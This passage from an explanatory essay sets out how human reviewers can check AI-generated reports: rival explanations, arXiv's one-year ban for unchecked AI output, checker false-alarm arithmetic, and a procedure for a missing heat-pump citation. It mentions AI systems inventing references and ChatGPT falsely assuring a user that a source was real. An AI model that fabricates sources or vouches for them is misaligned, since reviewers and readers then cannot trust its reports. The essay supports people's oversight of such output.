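The antibiotic prompt may have worked because doctors knew colleagues would read the reason they gave. It may also have worked because guidelines gave doctors almost no valid reason to prescribe antibiotics for these illnesses, while a patient on warfarin may sometimes need a painkiller despite the risk. The trials differed in too many ways to separate these explanations.

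The benefit faded once the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next year and was no longer significantly lower than in the comparison practices. Doctors who had received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers kept a significant advantage. An organisation that wants reviewers to justify accepting work after a failed check should therefore expect to keep prompting them.

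### Writing down a rival explanation

A reviewer can write a clear reason for dismissing a failed check and still be wrong, especially if it is the only reason they considered. Some firms could require the reviewer to write down at least one other explanation, in which the work is wrong, and then look for a fact that would distinguish the two. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a missing source is a government report outside the academic databases would also write that the AI may have invented it. The reviewer would then check the agency's website, which should carry the report if it exists.

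The evidence from auditing is encouraging but indirect. Listing a crude test's weaknesses made auditors harder to satisfy, and so did the memory aid for reviewers of working papers, but neither experiment required auditors to argue against a particular explanation. A direct test would give all the auditors the same explanation, ask half of them to write a rival explanation, and compare how many misstatements each half found. It would also need some accounts with no misstatement, to see whether writing rival explanations leads auditors to doubt true ones.

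The form of the exercise probably matters, because the instruction to write review notes had the opposite effect to the memory aid. A long list could also mislead, because thinking of five innocent causes and one serious one doesn't show that the odds are five to one. Innocent causes may come to mind more easily, as they did for auditors who saw the client's figures too early, so it seems sensible to write the serious one first.

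### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv, the main site for sharing physics, mathematics and computer science papers before peer review, announced a fixed penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, described the policy on the social network X. 404 Media quotes him as saying that if there is incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes invented references and a chatbot's leftover comments to the user. Authors are banned for one year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can submit them to arXiv.

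Under the policy, an invented reference counts as more than an isolated slip. Dietterich infers that authors who left one in their paper probably did not check the rest of the AI's work either. That is a good reason to stop trusting the paper, though parts of it may still be correct.

arXiv has some discretion in applying the penalty. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension. Only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. If a collaboration of thousands submits an offending paper, arXiv will rely on the collaboration to identify and punish the person responsible rather than suspend everyone.

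A precise rule also misses faults it doesn't cover. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, mentions one such fault, citing real papers for claims they do not support. An author could avoid the most obvious trigger for a ban by running the reference list through a checker without reading any of the sources.

Somebody has to confirm each case an automatic checker flags before penalizing the author, because many flags can be false. *HALLMARK (2026)* reports that the ICLR conference rejected papers with confirmed invented references in 2026 but found that its checker raised many false alarms. Suppose one reference in 200 is invented, and a checker flags 90% of invented references and 2% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 references, it would flag 45 invented ones and 199 genuine ones, so about four in five flags would be false.

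Confirming cases takes a lot of work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson points to an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, but if they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to fear the ban. Others object to the ban's severity. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes a professor, Jim Miller, who compares an invented reference to driving slightly over the speed limit.

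The ban is too recent to show whether it deters people, and its effect will be hard to measure. *LLM hallucinations in the wild (2026)* estimates the number of invented references from the rise in references that nobody can match to a source, compared with the years before language models were widely used. That method can reveal a trend across many papers but can't identify which authors broke the rule.

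### Deciding in advance and asking someone else

arXiv announced its penalty before knowing whose papers would fail. A single reviewer can do the same by writing down, before running a check, what result will count as a failure and what will happen next. The reviewer then cannot lower the standard after seeing an unwelcome result. The international rule on sampling errors serves a similar purpose by leaving auditors very little room to call an error an anomaly.

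Audit research supports committing to decisions before seeing the results. Auditors did better when they estimated a figure before seeing the client's version, and isolating part of an account was safer when they had defined the parts before seeing the errors. Neither result comes from reviews of AI output, where committing in advance is still only a proposal.

Rules set in advance can be wrong because nobody foresees every harmless cause of failure, such as the invisible character in a company's name that made the lookups fail. The reviewer should be able to correct such a rule for future work, but should need a colleague's agreement to change it for the report already under review.

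Sending failed checks to a second reviewer who has not heard the explanation is also only a proposal. Someone who receives only the claim and the source has to run the check again, unlike a reviewer of audit working papers. The second reviewer loses little by not hearing an excuse that the AI could give for almost any answer. If the excuse contains something testable, such as a corrected link, the second reviewer can look at it after searching.

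If the first reviewer sent over only the failures, the second reviewer would know that the first had found a problem. The first reviewer could prevent this by mixing in a few sources that were easy to find. In the earlier example, 140 of every 1,000 outputs failed a check, so the second searches would take about 23 hours at ten minutes each, plus the time spent on the added sources.

### Reviewing a report with a missing source

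Suppose an AI agent has written a report with 40 references for a school district about replacing gas boilers with heat pumps. The reviewer cannot find reference 17, a journal article cited for the claim that heat pumps cut schools' heating costs by 30%. The following procedure combines the rules above. Some parts have experimental support, but the full sequence is untested.

1. Before opening any reference, the reviewer writes down the rule. A reference fails if neither its link or other details nor a search for its title leads to the source, and one failure puts the whole report on hold.

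2. The reviewer searches by hand for anything that an automatic tool cannot match. *HalluCitation Matters (2026)*, a study of conference papers on language technology, gives a sensible order: follow any link or identifier, use the page numbers and venue, then search the web for the title. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools and found that incomplete records and limited databases held them back.

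3. If the source is still missing, the reviewer writes down the possible explanations and looks for what each one predicts.

| Explanation | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|
| Someone or some software garbled the details | The article under a slightly different title, year or page |
| Academic databases do not cover the source | The document on its publisher's own website |
| The AI combined parts of several real papers | Real authors or a real journal, but a different article at the cited pages |
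| The AI invented everything | No trace of the source outside the report |

Both innocent explanations are common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an automatic search matched 95.1% of references, and the genuine ones it missed were mostly non-academic sources or titles the software had misread. At that rate, the search would miss about two references in a list of 40. But Nature reports that AI-generated references often combine fragments of real publications, so finding a real author or journal does not show that the article exists.

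4. A second reviewer receives reference 17 and a few references that the first reviewer has found, with no explanation of why. After that search, someone asks the AI agent for a copy of the article or a working link. Asking whether the article is real would only invite the kind of assurance that ChatGPT gave Schwartz.

5. The reviewers check the other 39 references and read the sources behind the main conclusions. At two minutes each, looking up 39 references takes 78 minutes. Checking only ten at random would be faster, but if four of the 39 were invented, there would be a 29% chance of missing all four.

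The reviewers can then decide what to do with the report.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The article exists and supports the claim, and the other references are sound | Correct the details and accept |
| Nobody can find the article, but nothing shows that it is invented | Hold. Accept only if the other references are sound and the conclusions survive without the claim |
| The article is invented, but the other references are sound | Hold until someone has checked the report's other claims against their sources |
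| The article is invented, and so is another reference, or the main conclusion depends on the claim | Reject |

The reviewers need a definition of an invented reference to separate the second row from the third. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)*, a study of computing education papers, requires both repeated failed searches and a verifiably false detail, such as a page range that belongs to another article. *HalluCitation Matters* also counts a near match as invented if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, don't agree with any reliable source. These are good standards for accusing an author. A reviewer who is only deciding whether to rely on the 30% figure needs less evidence, because an article that nobody can find cannot support the figure, whoever made the mistake.

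The first failed search for a reference should lead to a hold. For example, suppose one reference in 20 is invented, and the first search misses every invented reference and 5% of genuine ones. A missing reference then has a 51% chance of being invented, which is too high to accept the reference and too low to justify an accusation. If the second reviewer would find four in five of the genuine references that the first one missed, a second failure raises the chance to 84%.

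If the district has to decide before the reviewers finish, a named manager could release the report without the 30% claim. A note on the first page would state which source is missing, how many of the other sources have been checked, and why the report could not wait. The manager should not use this exception if the recommendation to buy heat pumps depends on the missing figure.
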